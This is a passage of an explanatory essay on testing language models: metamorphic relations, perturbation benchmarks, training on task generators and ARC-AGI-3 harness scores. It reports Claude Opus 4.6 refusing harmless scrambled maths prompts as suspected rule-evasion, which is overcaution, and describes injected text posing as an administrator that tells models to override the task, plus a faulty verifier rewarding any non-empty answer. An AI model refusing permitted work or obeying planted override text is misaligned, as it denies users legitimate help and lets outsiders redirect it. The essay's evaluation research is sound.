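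The closed models in the original study date from 2024, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. New names and numbers had little clear effect even on these older models. By the paired formula, no change for GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o1-mini or o1-preview exceeded 1.8 standard errors.

For models this accurate, faults in the templates become a serious source of error. Enevoldsen and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 answer 20 instances of every template and reviewed each template on which it made a mistake. One question was how much more likely a person is to roll a number above 3 than to roll two even numbers in a row. The probabilities are one half and one quarter, so the answer could be 25 percentage points or a ratio, and the researchers specified percentage points in the question. In a test of 100 templates, one such question can lower a model's score by one percentage point, which is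 more than GPT-4o's score fell when all the names and numbers changed.

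## Metamorphic tests, which compare a system's answers with each other

Refilling a template works only if a program can calculate the right answer to each new question. No program can do this reliably for a translation, a summary or the mood of a film review, and human judgements are slow and expensive. Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed metamorphic testing in 1998 as a way round this difficulty, known as the oracle problem. The tester compares a system's outputs on related inputs, so no right answers are needed.

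### Relations in place of answers

For a system f that turns an input x into an output f(x), Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, define a metamorphic relation as an implication:

Rᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)), where n is at least 2.

If the inputs satisfy the input relation Rᵢ, the outputs must satisfy the output relation Rₒ. The tester alters a source input to make one or more follow-up inputs that satisfy Rᵢ. If the outputs break Rₒ, at least one of them is wrong.

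Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, use a broader definition that also lets the follow-up input depend on the system's first output. They stress that a relation must be a necessary property of a correct system, because otherwise a violation would not prove a fault.

Someone testing a program that computes sines may not know the sine of 0.5 radians, but sin(x) = sin(π − x) for every x. The source input is x, the follow-up input is π − x, and the two outputs must be equal apart from rounding.

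Suppose the program uses the approximation x − x³/6 + x⁵/120, which is accurate only near zero. It returns 0.479 for 0.5 and 0.641 for π − 0.5. These should be equal, so the difference exposes the bug. But if a sign error makes the program compute −sin(x), it returns −0.479 both times and passes. Adding the relations sin(−x) = −sin(x) and sin²(x) + sin²(π/2 − x) = 1 doesn't help, because −sin(x) satisfies both. Checking the program against a single known value, sin(π/2) = 1, reveals the error.

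### Two related methods for ordinary software

In property-based testing, a programmer states a general rule and a tool checks it on many random inputs. Claessen and Hughes (2000) introduced the best-known tool, *QuickCheck*. One rule for a function that reverses lists is that reversing a list twice must restore the original. A broken function that returns every list unchanged would pass this check but fail a second one, which requires that joining two lists and reversing the result give the same list as reversing each one and joining them in the opposite order.

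Both rules are also metamorphic relations, because they compare several runs of the function. Property-based testing is broader, since a property can concern a single run, such as the requirement that a sorting function's output be in order.

Compilers, which translate programs into machine instructions, also face the oracle problem, because it is hard to say what a long random program should print. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, which generates random C programs. The tester translates each program with several compilers and runs the results. If the printed values differ, at least one compiler has a bug. The test misses any bug that makes all the compilers produce the same wrong output.

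In *Compiler Validation via Equivalence Modulo Inputs*, Le, Afshari and Su (2014) found a way to do this with one compiler. They ran a program on a fixed input, noted which lines never executed, deleted some of those lines and compiled the program again. The shortened program had to print the same result on the same input.

### Relations for learned systems

A metamorphic relation can require a learned system's output to stay the same when the input is altered, or to change in a predictable way. *DeepTest* (Tian, Pei and colleagues, 2018) tested neural networks that steer a car from camera images. It altered the images with effects such as rain, fog and blur, and checked whether the steering angle stayed close to what it should be. It had to allow some deviation, because slightly different angles can both be safe. Mirroring an image of an empty road would instead require a predictable change,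 with a left turn becoming a right turn.

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) applied both kinds of relation to language systems in *Beyond Accuracy: Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with CheckList*. Changing the city in a complaint to an airline should leave the predicted sentiment the same, and adding an insult should not make it more positive.

Whether a relation is valid can depend on the form of the output. Zheng and colleagues give the example of replacing "The movie is good" with "The movie is excellent". A system that chooses between positive, neutral and negative should give both sentences the same label, but one that gives a score should probably score the second higher. Cho and colleagues make the same point about changing "great" to "superb".

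### The largest study of language models

Cho and colleagues searched the literature up to mid-2024 and found 44 papers that stated metamorphic relations for language tasks, all from 2018 or later. They collected 191 relations and built 36 of them into a testing tool, which they describe in *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026). The user supplies a model, a task prompt, texts without answers and the relations to test. LLMORPH alters each text, runs the model on both versions with the same prompt and lists the pairs whose outputs break a relation. Simple functions make changes such as typing errors, and a language model paraphrases the texts.

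In one example, GPT-4o was asked which geological features glaciers form, and had to use only a given passage or answer "unknown". The passage calls the area in which a glacier forms a cirque but doesn't mention that glaciers carve cirques, so "unknown" was correct. GPT-4o gave that answer at first, but answered "cirque" after LLMORPH added some spaces. The tool reported the inconsistency without having to determine which answer was right.

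In their main study, Cho and colleagues tested GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, an open model, on four tasks with 1,000 inputs each. The tasks were answering questions about a passage, deciding whether one statement follows from another (natural language inference), scoring sentiment, and naming the relation between two people or things. Over 561,267 tests, the models broke the metamorphic relation being tested 18% of the time on average, ranging from 14% for GPT-4 to 21% for Hermes 2. The table shows the rates for some of the metamorphic relations.

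| Change to the input | Required effect on the output | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Add a random sentence at the end | Same answer | 11% |
| Paraphrase the text | Same answer | 17% |
| Swap some letters | Same answer | 18% |
| Put nouns and adjectives in capitals | Stronger sentiment | 21% |
| Remove key words | Different answer | 39% |
| Swap two names in a one-way relation, such as parent and child | Opposite relation | 80% |
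| Compare two statements that both follow from a third | No contradiction between them | 0% |

These rates don't show which change disturbs a model most, because some relations are easier to satisfy than others. In the last row, for example, only one of the three possible labels, "contradiction", breaks the relation. The 80% for swapped names is also uncertain, because Cho and colleagues suspect that questions with several valid answers raised it, although they list this relation among those with many failures and few false alarms.

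Language models can also give different answers to the same text. If a model has a 90% chance of choosing the right one of two labels on each run, two independent runs on the same text will give different labels 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). This happens to equal the violation rate in the study.

To see whether randomness caused the violations, the researchers reran 99,099 failing pairs nine times each. Counting the first run, 62% of the pairs failed at least six times out of ten. If every pair had an 18% chance of failing on each run, only about 1% would have failed that often. Randomness therefore explains some but not most of the violations.

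### False alarms

A metamorphic test raises a false alarm if the relation should not have applied to that pair of inputs, or if the comparison program misjudges two acceptable answers. Cho and colleagues sampled three violations from each combination of model, task and relation, checked them by hand, and judged 62% genuine. They give the sample size as both 937 and 967. For individual relations and tasks, the share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70%. If 62% of all violations were genuine, the failure rate would be about 11% instead of 18%. This estimate is rough because the sample gave rare and common kinds of violation equal weight.

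The most common cause was a faulty change to the input. For instance, one misspelling changed "capital" to "apitpul" in "What is the capital of Chile?", which a reader might not recognise. The opposite fault occurs when the relation requires a different answer but the change is too small to produce one. If the tool removes a word that the question didn't need, the model is right to repeat its answer.

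Comparing free-form answers caused further errors. The tool converts each answer to a list of numbers representing its meaning, and counts two answers as equivalent if their similarity is above 0.8. This method often failed to match "unknown" with a longer statement that the passage gave no answer. It also treated "son" and "successor" as conflicting descriptions of Charles II's relation to Charles I, although both are correct. Natural language inference had no such errors, because the answer is always one of three fixed labels.

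Rerunning a test doesn't remove false alarms caused by a faulty change. In the repeated runs, 46% of these false alarms recurred all ten times, compared with 21% of the genuine failures. The faulty change gives the question a different correct answer, so even a perfectly consistent model will keep "failing".

False alarms matter more as models improve. Suppose rewording changes the correct answer in a share v of the pairs, and the model notices this and answers accordingly. If it gives inconsistent answers to a share e of the remaining pairs, the tester sees a violation rate of

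v + (1 − v)e.

With v = 5% and e = 20%, the violation rate is 24%, and about a fifth of the violations are false alarms. For a better model with e = 1%, the rate is 6%, and more than four fifths are false alarms. A test suite adequate for a weak model can therefore be almost useless for a strong one.

### Choosing changes that are likely to cause a failure

Random changes to an input usually leave a model's answer unchanged. In *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, Chen and Besenk (2026) tried to find failures faster by changing the words that influenced the model most. They tested small models trained to classify film reviews, news articles and software issue reports.

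Their best measure of a word's influence was occlusion, which hides the word and records how much the model's output changes:

influence of word t = f(x) − f(x without t).

If hiding "superb" lowers the probability of a positive label from 0.95 to 0.13, the word has an influence of 0.82. A language model then rewrites the text, for example by replacing "superb" with "good". In other tests, it inserts a distracting word, such as "disaster", in a way meant to preserve the overall meaning.

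Two automatic filters remove unsuitable rewrites. The first estimates the probability that the original implies the rewrite and the probability of the reverse, and uses the lower of the two. The second rejects rewrites that are much less natural than the original, as measured by how well GPT-2 predicts their words.

When the researchers deleted the most influential word from film reviews, the DistilBERT model changed its answer in 17.57% of cases. Most of these changes were probably not errors, because deleting "boring" from "a boring film", for example, removes the reason for a negative label. The filters reduced the rate to 1.71%.

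Guided rewriting by a language model produced verified failures in 3.70% of cases on average, compared with about 1.6% for simple rules, which gives the headline result of 2.30 times as many. Most of the improvement came from the rewriting and little from the guidance. When the language model rewrote randomly chosen words, the rate was still about 3.3%, twice that of the simple rules.

A verified failure is also not always a real failure. The first filter's threshold is only 0.08, so a rewrite passes it even if the program gives a low probability that the two texts mean the same thing. One published example changes "It provides a fresh perspective" to "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective". The rewrite scores 0.65 and passes both filters, but a model that no longer classifies the sentence as praise may well be right.

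Human annotators checked the filters on a sample of rewrites. They judged that 94.7% of the rewrites accepted by the meaning filter had kept their original label. They also judged that 66 of the 108 it rejected had kept theirs, so the filter discards many valid tests. The 5% of accepted rewrites with a changed label are about as numerous as the verified failures. A good model is especially likely to change its answer on those rewrites, so false alarms could make up a large part of the failures. Annotators would have to examine a sample of failures separately to measure how large.

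Hyun, Ali and Babar (2025), in *Search-based Selection of Metamorphic Relations for Optimized Robustness Testing*, searched for effective combinations of changes, such as deleting letters and replacing words in the same text. They started with 240 relations and used a genetic algorithm to look for groups that caused many failures while using few tokens. The algorithm keeps a population of candidate groups, joins parts of the best ones, makes random alterations and repeats. They tested Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B on sentiment analysis and summarisation.

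A search like this could raise the failure rate just by turning the text into nonsense, on which every model fails. Hyun and colleagues therefore multiply the failure rate by the similarity between the original and altered texts. In their illustration, a mild change with a failure rate of 0.33 and a similarity of 0.87 scores 0.29, while a severe change with a failure rate of 0.68 and a similarity of 0.11 scores 0.07. This favours readable texts, but a similarity score can miss a small change that reverses the meaning, such as removing "not".

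All four versions of the search did better than random selection. Replacing letters with similar-looking symbols and replacing words with synonyms that fit the context were among the most effective changes for both models and tasks. The score combines failures, similarity and cost, and the study has no human count of false alarms like the one by Cho and colleagues. The results are therefore more useful for deciding which changes to try first than for estimating how often a model fails.

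### Why a consistently wrong system passes

Like the sine program with the wrong sign, language models often give wrong answers that still satisfy the relation. Cho and colleagues used texts with known answers, so they could count the errors that their relations missed. In natural language inference, the models got the original question wrong in about 29% of tests. The relation still held in most of these cases, which made up about 23% of all tests. A model that misunderstands a text usually misunderstands its paraphrase too, so a tester without the answers would have missed about four fifths of the errors.

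Checking the relations also revealed problems that the known answers didn't. In another 13% of tests on this task, the original answer was right but the relation failed. Some of these are false alarms, but in the others the model must have got the altered question wrong.

A low violation rate doesn't establish that a model is good. A model that labels every pair of statements "neutral" would never break a relation that requires the same answer. It would break relations that require the answer to change, which is a reason to use both kinds. When the tester has the correct answers, it is better to report accuracy as well. Lunardi and colleagues did so and found that paraphrasing lowered scores but left the ranking of models fairly stable.

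### Scrambled mathematics problems

Researchers also have to decide which relations a system should satisfy. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) uses 13 changes to the text of problems from the AIME competition. Twlve of them scramble the text or substitute parts of it, and a program can reverse these exactly. The other adds double negatives, which a program can also remove. None of the changes affects the numbers, the logic or the correct answer.

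Some changes affect words, for example by inserting "not not" before an adjective or replacing terms with their opposites and defining the replacements. Others reverse the order of words or letters, mix two problems together, or write the text along a zigzag path in a grid. The prompt explains how to decode every change except the double negatives, which need no explanation. The answers are known, so the researchers could mark each reply directly, and a model could not pass by being consistently wrong.

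The paper tested eight models on problems from 2024 and 2025. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Open models lost much more. The 7-billion-parameter version of Nemotron had the largest average drop, given as 54% in the abstract and 53% in the main text. Qwen3-30B lost 47%.

Golikov and colleagues conclude that the open models' reasoning is overfitted to standard text, but a scrambled problem requires the model to decode the text before it can do any mathematics. In one version, the text runs back and forth along the rows of a grid, and in another it runs up and down the columns. On the 2024 problems, Gemini scored 99% with rows and 65% with columns, while Qwen3 fell from 16% to about 1%. Since the mathematics was identical, these differences must come from decoding. A long decoding step also left less room for the solution, because the models could write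 at most 32,000 tokens and an answer cut off by that limit counted as wrong.

To test reasoning without decoding, Golikov and colleagues gave models several ordinary problems in one prompt and scored only the last. Accuracy declined for all the open models, which ranged from 7 to 120 billion parameters. In the open models whose attention the researchers traced, the middle and later layers still gave about 10% to 16.5% of their attention to the earlier problems while the model worked on the last one. The researchers argue that this leftover text interferes with reasoning. The measurements fit that explanation, but they don't show that accuracy would recover if the model gave the earlier problems less attention.

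Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy dropped by 52% on average, mostly because it refused to process prompts with scrambled symbols. The researchers suspect that its safety filters misclassified these prompts as attempts to get round its rules. A refusal is as useless as a mistake to someone who needs the answer, but it isn't evidence of weak mathematical reasoning. People use scrambled text to hide forbidden requests, so a developer might deliberately make a model treat it differently from ordinary text. Reporting refusals separately, as this benchmark does in its charts, lets readers decide whether to count them.

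### The same problems in obscure programming languages

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested a more demanding relation. If a model can write a program for a task in Python, it should also be able to write one in an unfamiliar language when the prompt includes the documentation. The benchmark uses five languages designed as jokes or puzzles. Brainfuck has eight commands, Befunge-98 programs run in different directions across a grid, and Whitespace uses only spaces, tabs and line breaks. Unlambda builds programs from a few elementary functions, and Shakespeare programs look like plays.

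The 80 problems range from adding two numbers to finding the longest increasing subsequence, in four levels of difficulty. A program must pass all six test cases to solve a problem. The best models solved every problem in both Python and JavaScript. GPT-5.4 had the highest score in any of the obscure languages, solving 9 of the 80 problems (11.2%) in Befunge-98. It had up to five attempts, with feedback from running its program. No model solved anything in Whitespace, and the few successes in the other languages were all on the easiest level. Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised accuracy by only 0.8 points on average.

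Sharma and Chopra attribute the collapse to leaving the training distribution. They can't inspect the training data of closed models, so they use the number of public GitHub projects labelled with each language as a proxy for how common it is in that data. Python has 684,596 projects, Brainfuck has 2,028 and Shakespeare has 11.

The comparison with Python shows that the models could solve the underlying problems, but it doesn't separate the effect of unfamiliarity from that of difficulty. Sharma and Chopra agree that the languages are hard by design. All five are Turing-complete, so they can in principle express any computation, but a short loop in Python may take hundreds of symbols in Brainfuck, all of which must be correct. An experienced programmer would also solve fewer problems in these languages than in Python.

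The scores don't closely follow the number of public projects either. Befunge-98 has 86 projects and the best results, while Whitespace has 125 and no successes. Sharma and Chopra nevertheless class Befunge-98, along with Brainfuck, as relatively well represented and Whitespace as one of the rarest languages. Either the project counts poorly reflect what is in the training data, or the design of the language strongly affects the scores.

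The kinds of error are more informative. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, most of GPT-5.4's programs were valid, but many did the wrong thing, often because of a small slip such as being one position off. In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, 70% to 100% of its attempts failed before they could run, so it had not learned the grammar from the documentation. A fairer test of unfamiliarity would use a newly invented language that is about as convenient as Python. If accuracy in that language stayed near 100%, the main obstacle would be the design of the obscure languages.

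### Increasing the severity, and questions with no answer

Both benchmarks apply each change at a single strength. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, August 2026) introduces a test with five levels of severity. The test contains 4,473 altered versions of the 100 school arithmetic questions used to build GSM-Symbolic. Six kinds of change should leave the answer the same: paraphrasing, typing errors, new formatting, irrelevant sentences, extra background and conflicting instructions. A seventh makes the question unanswerable, so the model should decline to give a number.

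Automatic checks remove versions that have lost their meaning. For most kinds of change, the share of characters that differ from the original then determines the level. A version intended for level 3 counts as level 2 if its measured change falls in the level 2 range. This makes the levels reproducible, but a long, clear paraphrase can get a higher level than a short edit that is harder to understand.

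The collapse point is the first level at which accuracy falls below 80% of the model's accuracy on the original questions. For a model that scores 95% on the original questions, the threshold is 76%. If it then scores 94%, 90%, 81%, 74% and 60% on the five levels, it collapses at level 4. Each level of each kind of change has about 128 tests on average, which gives an accuracy near 76% a standard error of almost 4 points, so chance can easily move a collapse point by one level.

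Golsefid tested o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4-mini, all older or smaller than the leading models of the time. The stronger ones performed well when the wording or format changed. Some kinds of added context sharply reduced GPT-4o-mini's performance but caused Gemini 2.5 Flash no trouble.

The accuracy of all four fell sharply under conflicting instructions, which ranged from a mild suggestion to use another method to text that claimed to come from an administrator and told the model to override the task. The test counts only the original answer as correct. That is reasonable if the extra text comes from an outsider trying to mislead the model, but a user who adds "ignore the discount" to their own question may want a different calculation.

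The models reliably declined to answer unanswerable questions that lacked essential information or cited invented evidence. When a question rested on an impossible premise, they usually calculated a number anyway. A test that required the same answer after every change would have counted those answers as successes.

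## What is left to test once models train on the generators

When a developer trains a model on a public generator, the generator's tests become familiar to the model even if the developer copies none of their questions. A search of the training data for test questions may therefore find nothing. The tester then has to work out what is still new to the model and what a higher score on it would mean.

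### How a model learns from a verifier

Developers mostly use generators for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The generator writes a question, the model writes several answers, and the verifier marks each one. The training program then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. In GRPO, a widely used version of this method, an answer with reward r gets the weight

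(r − m) / s,

where m is the mean and s the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight answers are right and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, the right answers get a weight of +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Nobody has to write out a solution or mark anything by hand.

The model learns nothing from a question if its eight answers are all right or all wrong. If it has a probability p of answering correctly, the chance of getting both right and wrong answers is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸. This is 99% when p is 50%, but only 8% when p is 1% or 99%. A difficulty setting is therefore as useful for training as for testing. When Zeng and colleagues trained a model on only the easiest levels of a task, it mastered them and stopped learning. When they used levels from 0 to 100, few problems were suitably difficult. Raising the level as the model improved worked better.

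*TRON*, a newer library by Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), has 520 generators that each produce an image and a question about it. One produces a triangle with two labelled angles, and the task is to find the third. *REASONING CORE*, another newer library, by Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler (2026), has 50 generators for tasks such as planning and completing proofs. The researchers use them mainly for supervised training, in which a model learns to reproduce one stored answer per question.

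### A ladder of held-out material

Held-out material is whatever the trainer keeps back for the test. The table orders it by distance from the training data, using the example of a model trained to sort lists of up to 20 numbers.

| Held out | Example | What a gain shows |
|---|---|---|
| New seeds | Other lists of up to 20 numbers | The model isn't just repeating stored answers |
| New settings | Lists of 50 numbers | Its method works beyond the training range |
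| New generators in a familiar family | Finding the median of a list | The skill carries over to related tasks |
| New families | Logic puzzles | The model learned something general, or learned how this library wants its answers |
| Tasks not made by a generator | Exam questions written by people | Practice helps outside generated tasks |

Procgen's standard test uses new seeds, and success on such a test is weak evidence about the other rows. Sileo and colleagues trained a small model separately on each of 95 tasks from Reasoning Gym, the library of more than 100 generators. Training on the tasks it fully mastered did not improve its results on an outside benchmark more than training on the others did. The largest improvements came from tasks it only partly learned.

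The four training studies don't report separate scores for levels above the training range in their main results, so the best evidence on new settings still comes from small models trained on addition, commands and similar tasks. The four training studies do cover the last three rows. Gains in the table below are in percentage points.

| Library | Trained on | Held out | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning Gym | Tasks from one family | Another task in that family | 2.0 to 11.7 |
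| Reasoning Gym | One family | Other families | −2.3 to 29.1 |
| Reasoning Gym | Algebra, arithmetic and geometry | GSM8K and MATH | 0.5 to 9.7 |
| RLVE | 1 to 256 generators | 50 other generators | Larger with more generators |
| RLVE | All 400 generators | Six outside benchmarks | 3.4 on average |
| TRON | All 520 generators | Ten outside benchmarks | 2.5 to 3.1 on average |
| Reasoning Core | All 50 generators, supervised | Four outside benchmarks | 0.6 to 8.6 |

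### What the gains show

Stojanovski and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on Reasoning Gym. Each test within a family used 50 problems and three training runs. The smallest gain, 2 points, equals one problem in 50, so it could easily be due to chance.

Some gains on new families were much larger. Training on algorithmic tasks raised accuracy from 24% to 53% in algebra and from 1% to 23% in geometry. The two sets of tests used different questions, so these results don't show that practice helps distant tasks more than related ones. The model may also have learned how to present its answers. Stojanovski and colleagues say that rewards rose sharply at the start of training partly because the model picked up the required format. Their test scores count only correct answers, but better formatting could still raise them, because a verifier can't credit a correct answer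 that it fails to find. A training run that rewarded only the format would show how much formatting contributed.

Outside benchmarks have their own formats and answer keys. On GSM8K, the Qwen model and a Llama model each gained 0.5 points, which could be chance, since the standard error of the difference is about 1.6 points. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, Llama gained 1.1 points, which could also be chance, while Qwen gained 9.7.

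Faulty verifiers are another reason to test models outside the library. Sileo and colleagues confirmed serious faults in 13 of 105 Reasoning Gym tasks, including a verifier that gives full marks to any non-empty answer. A model could get a perfect score on new seeds of that task without learning to do it.

For RLVE, Zeng and colleagues set aside 50 of their 400 generators at random and made 50 test problems with each. They trained four models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of the remaining generators. Accuracy on the held-out generators rose with the number of training generators for every model. Since one generator can supply unlimited questions, the improvement must have come from the variety of tasks. However, a random split leaves many held-out generators with similar ones in the training set. The result is therefore good evidence of transfer to new tasks of a familiar kind, but weaker evidence of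 transfer to new kinds of task. A stricter test would hold out every network problem or every logic puzzle.

Zeng and colleagues also trained a model that had stopped improving on its original 136,000 problems. After about 1,100 GPU hours on all 400 generators, it gained an average of 3.37 points across six benchmarks of mathematics, programming and logic. Training it for another 3,600 hours on the original problems instead added 0.49 points. The generated tasks were more useful here than an exhausted dataset, but new problems written by people might have worked just as well. A second, fairer experiment compared the generators with DeepMath-103K, a large collection of difficult mathematics problems. Training on the generators gave scores about 2 points higher overall and about the same on AIME, the competition exam. Both experiments used models with 1.5 billion parameters.

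TRON improved the average score of three image-and-text models, but the main results compare each model only with itself before this training, so any further reinforcement learning on images might have produced some of the gain. The researchers also trained five specialists, each on one category of generator, such as counting or diagrams. The specialist with the most similar training images scored highest on only one of the ten benchmarks. On a maze test, the mathematics specialist gained 20 points and the spatial specialist gained 16.7.

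Yang and colleagues conclude that transfer depends more on the underlying capability than on what the images look like. This is plausible, but they have no independent measure of which capability each benchmark requires. The maze scores are all multiples of 1/30, so the test probably had 30 questions. If so, the two specialists' gains differ by only one correct answer.

For Reasoning Core, Sileo and colleagues replaced a fifth of a 3-billion-parameter model's supervised training data with generated questions. The model's average score over five runs on DROP, a test of questions about short passages, rose from 33.1 to 41.7. Scores on the other three benchmarks rose by 0.6 to 1.7 points. DROP's questions have short answers, as the generated ones do, so format could explain part of the rise. But another generated collection with short answers lowered the DROP score slightly, which suggests that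 format wasn't the only cause.

Training on generated tasks can also lower a model's scores on other benchmarks. Sileo and colleagues trained a model on Reasoning Gym in one reinforcement-learning run, and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell below where it started. They treat this as instability in that run rather than a fault of the library.

### Gains that shrink with distance

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, measured how the benefit of training changes with distance from the training questions. They used 44,785 problems from existing benchmarks, not from generators. A program converted each problem to a vector representing its meaning. The cosine distance between two vectors u and v is

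1 − (u·v)/(‖u‖‖v‖),

which is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they are perpendicular.

The researchers sorted the problems into three clusters and used reinforcement learning to train two Qwen models on the 2,000 problems nearest the centre of one cluster. They then divided the remaining problems into five equal groups by distance from the centre of the training set and drew 80 test questions from each. The table shows the change in accuracy from the untrained models, in percentage points.

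| Distance from training | 3-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest fifth | +2.25 | +7.25 |
| Second | +1.25 | +6.50 |
| Third | 0.00 | +5.00 |
| Fourth | −1.00 | +1.25 |
| Farthest fifth | −3.75 | −2.50 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that optimising for one distribution can harm a model's performance on others. The losses behind this claim are small, equivalent to two or three questions out of 80. If training changes the result on one question in ten, each figure in the table has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so neither loss is clearly real. The larger model's gain falls by 9.75 points from the nearest group to the farthest, which is about two standard errors of the difference. The evidence that gains shrink with distance is therefore stronger than the evidence that they become losses. The distance measure is also imperfect, because it can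 place two problems far apart when they need the same method but have different stories.

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues trained models directly on the test questions. Their "oracle performance gap" compares the result with ordinary training:

(accuracy after training on the test set − accuracy after training on the training set) / accuracy after training on the test set.

The 7-billion-parameter model scored 68.8% on MATH before this training and 74.0% after it, whether it trained on the official training set or on the test set itself. The two training sets also led to nearly the same scores on the other benchmarks. The researchers infer that testing a model on unseen questions no longer reveals much about generalisation, because training on the questions gives no advantage.

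Another possible reason is that a reward carries too little information for the model to memorise answers. When the researchers used supervised training instead, the same model scored 64.2% with the test answers as training data and 42.0% with worked solutions to the training questions. But if reinforcement learning rarely leads to memorisation, a test with new seeds rules out something that was already unlikely.

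The study also casts doubt on Reasoning Gym's largest gain on an outside benchmark. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on MATH rose from 48.5% to 58.2% after training on Reasoning Gym, but Chen and colleagues measured the same model at 62.2% without extra training. The two teams used different testing methods and perhaps different selections of questions. Even so, part of the 9.7-point gain may have come from the model learning to format its answers so that Stojanovski and colleagues' scoring software could read them.

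Another test replaced a familiar rule with an invented one, such as doing addition and subtraction before multiplication and division. The larger trained model scored 74.8% on ordinary problems and 41.2% on the altered ones. It often got the altered problems wrong because it applied the usual rule. The study gives no score for the untrained model on these problems, so training may not have caused the drop.

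### How far one example carries

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Generalization Spectrum*, propose testing a model at several distances from each training example. They trained a small Qwen model on 64 programming contest problems in two ways. In supervised training, the model imitated reference solutions in Python. In reinforcement learning, it was rewarded for programs that passed the tests. For each training problem, they prepared four test problems, 256 in all.

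A model that has memorised more of the training problems may also do better on similar ones. The researchers therefore compared versions of the model that solved about the same share of the training problems. The table shows the results for versions that solved about 60% of them.

| Test problem | Untrained | Supervised | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training problem itself | 26% | 61% | 60% |
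| Same problem, solution in C++ | 24% | 41% | 54% |
| Same task, new story | 29% | 31% | 38% |
| Different problem, same type of algorithm | 24% | 19% | 33% |
| Unrelated problem | 22% | 22% | 35% |

The supervised model's gains almost disappeared when the story changed, which an ordinary test score would not show. Its C++ programs also failed to compile 17.6% of the time, compared with 5.5% after reinforcement learning. Supervised training on the model's own correct solutions lowered the failure rate to 6.8% and preserved more of its ability on distant problems. The damage therefore seems to come more from imitating someone else's solutions than from supervised training itself.

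With hints about the right algorithm, the model reached 60% on the training problems after 60 or 70 steps of reinforcement learning instead of 170, but it did worse on the two kinds of problem most distant from them. A developer who looked only at the training tasks would have preferred the hints.

Each row has only 64 problems, so a score can have a standard error of up to about 6 points. When Zhang and colleagues used 256 training problems, reinforcement learning kept its advantage on close variants, but the two methods did about equally well on distant ones. The gain was 13 points on unrelated problems and 9 points on problems with the same type of algorithm, so some of the improvement was probably a general gain in contest programming, not knowledge carried over from a particular example.

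### Secret settings and secret generators

A tester can publish a generator but keep the test settings secret. This stops a developer from targeting those settings, but not from training on a range wide enough to include them. RLVE, for example, puts no upper limit on difficulty. Secret settings work better when there are many independent ones, because training is then less likely to cover every combination.

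A test that uses a secret seed and settings can still be made reproducible later. Before the test, the tester can publish a cryptographic hash of the seed and settings, a short fingerprint that doesn't reveal them. Publishing the seed and settings afterwards lets anyone regenerate the questions and use the hash to check that the tester didn't change either. Developers can then train on those settings, so the next test needs new ones.

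Keeping the whole generator secret gives stronger protection. A model may still do better because it has practised on related generators, as RLVE's held-out tests showed. If the test is meant to measure how well a model handles new tasks, that gain is a real improvement, not a flaw in the test.

But outsiders can't check a secret generator for mistakes. Sileo and colleagues could examine Reasoning Gym's code, questions and verifiers because all three were public. A secret library with a similar share of faults would produce wrong scores that nobody else could explain. An independent auditor could inspect the code in confidence, but readers would then have to trust the auditor. A generator also becomes less secret with use, because testing a model that runs on its developer's servers means sending the questions there, and a few hundred questions may be enough for someone to write a similar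 generator.

### Private hand-made tasks and ARC-AGI-3

Private tasks designed by people avoid a generator's regularities. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of interactive games. An AI agent gets no instructions and has to discover each game's rules and goal by playing (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). The blogger ddxgz counts 135 environments, split into public, semi-private and fully private sets (*ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap between frontier models*). GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on the semi-private set in the spring, against a human baseline of 100%.

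On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private games with one harness and 99.9% with another. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* attributes the difference to how each harness handles the model's memory. With the Standard harness, the model can carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

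Suppose that after 30 actions the model works out that red tiles open doors. With the Standard harness, the model loses this discovery if it doesn't write it in its notes, and may need more actions to find it again. The benchmark compares the number of actions the model takes with the number people needed, so repeated exploration lowers the score. With the adapter, the reasoning that led to the discovery is still available.

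The adapter made more difference than the amount of reasoning. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to none. The adapter's 99.9% run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the Standard run. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) describes a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

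Both of Astra's scores are valid, but they measure different systems. The Standard score is the right one for comparing models from different developers, because every model gets the same form of memory. Sol scored 7.8% with that harness, so the like-for-like improvement is from 7.8% to 62.7%. The Next Web admits that its launch coverage compared 7.8% with 99.9%. The adapter score better measures what Astra can do on these games with the memory system its developer built for it.

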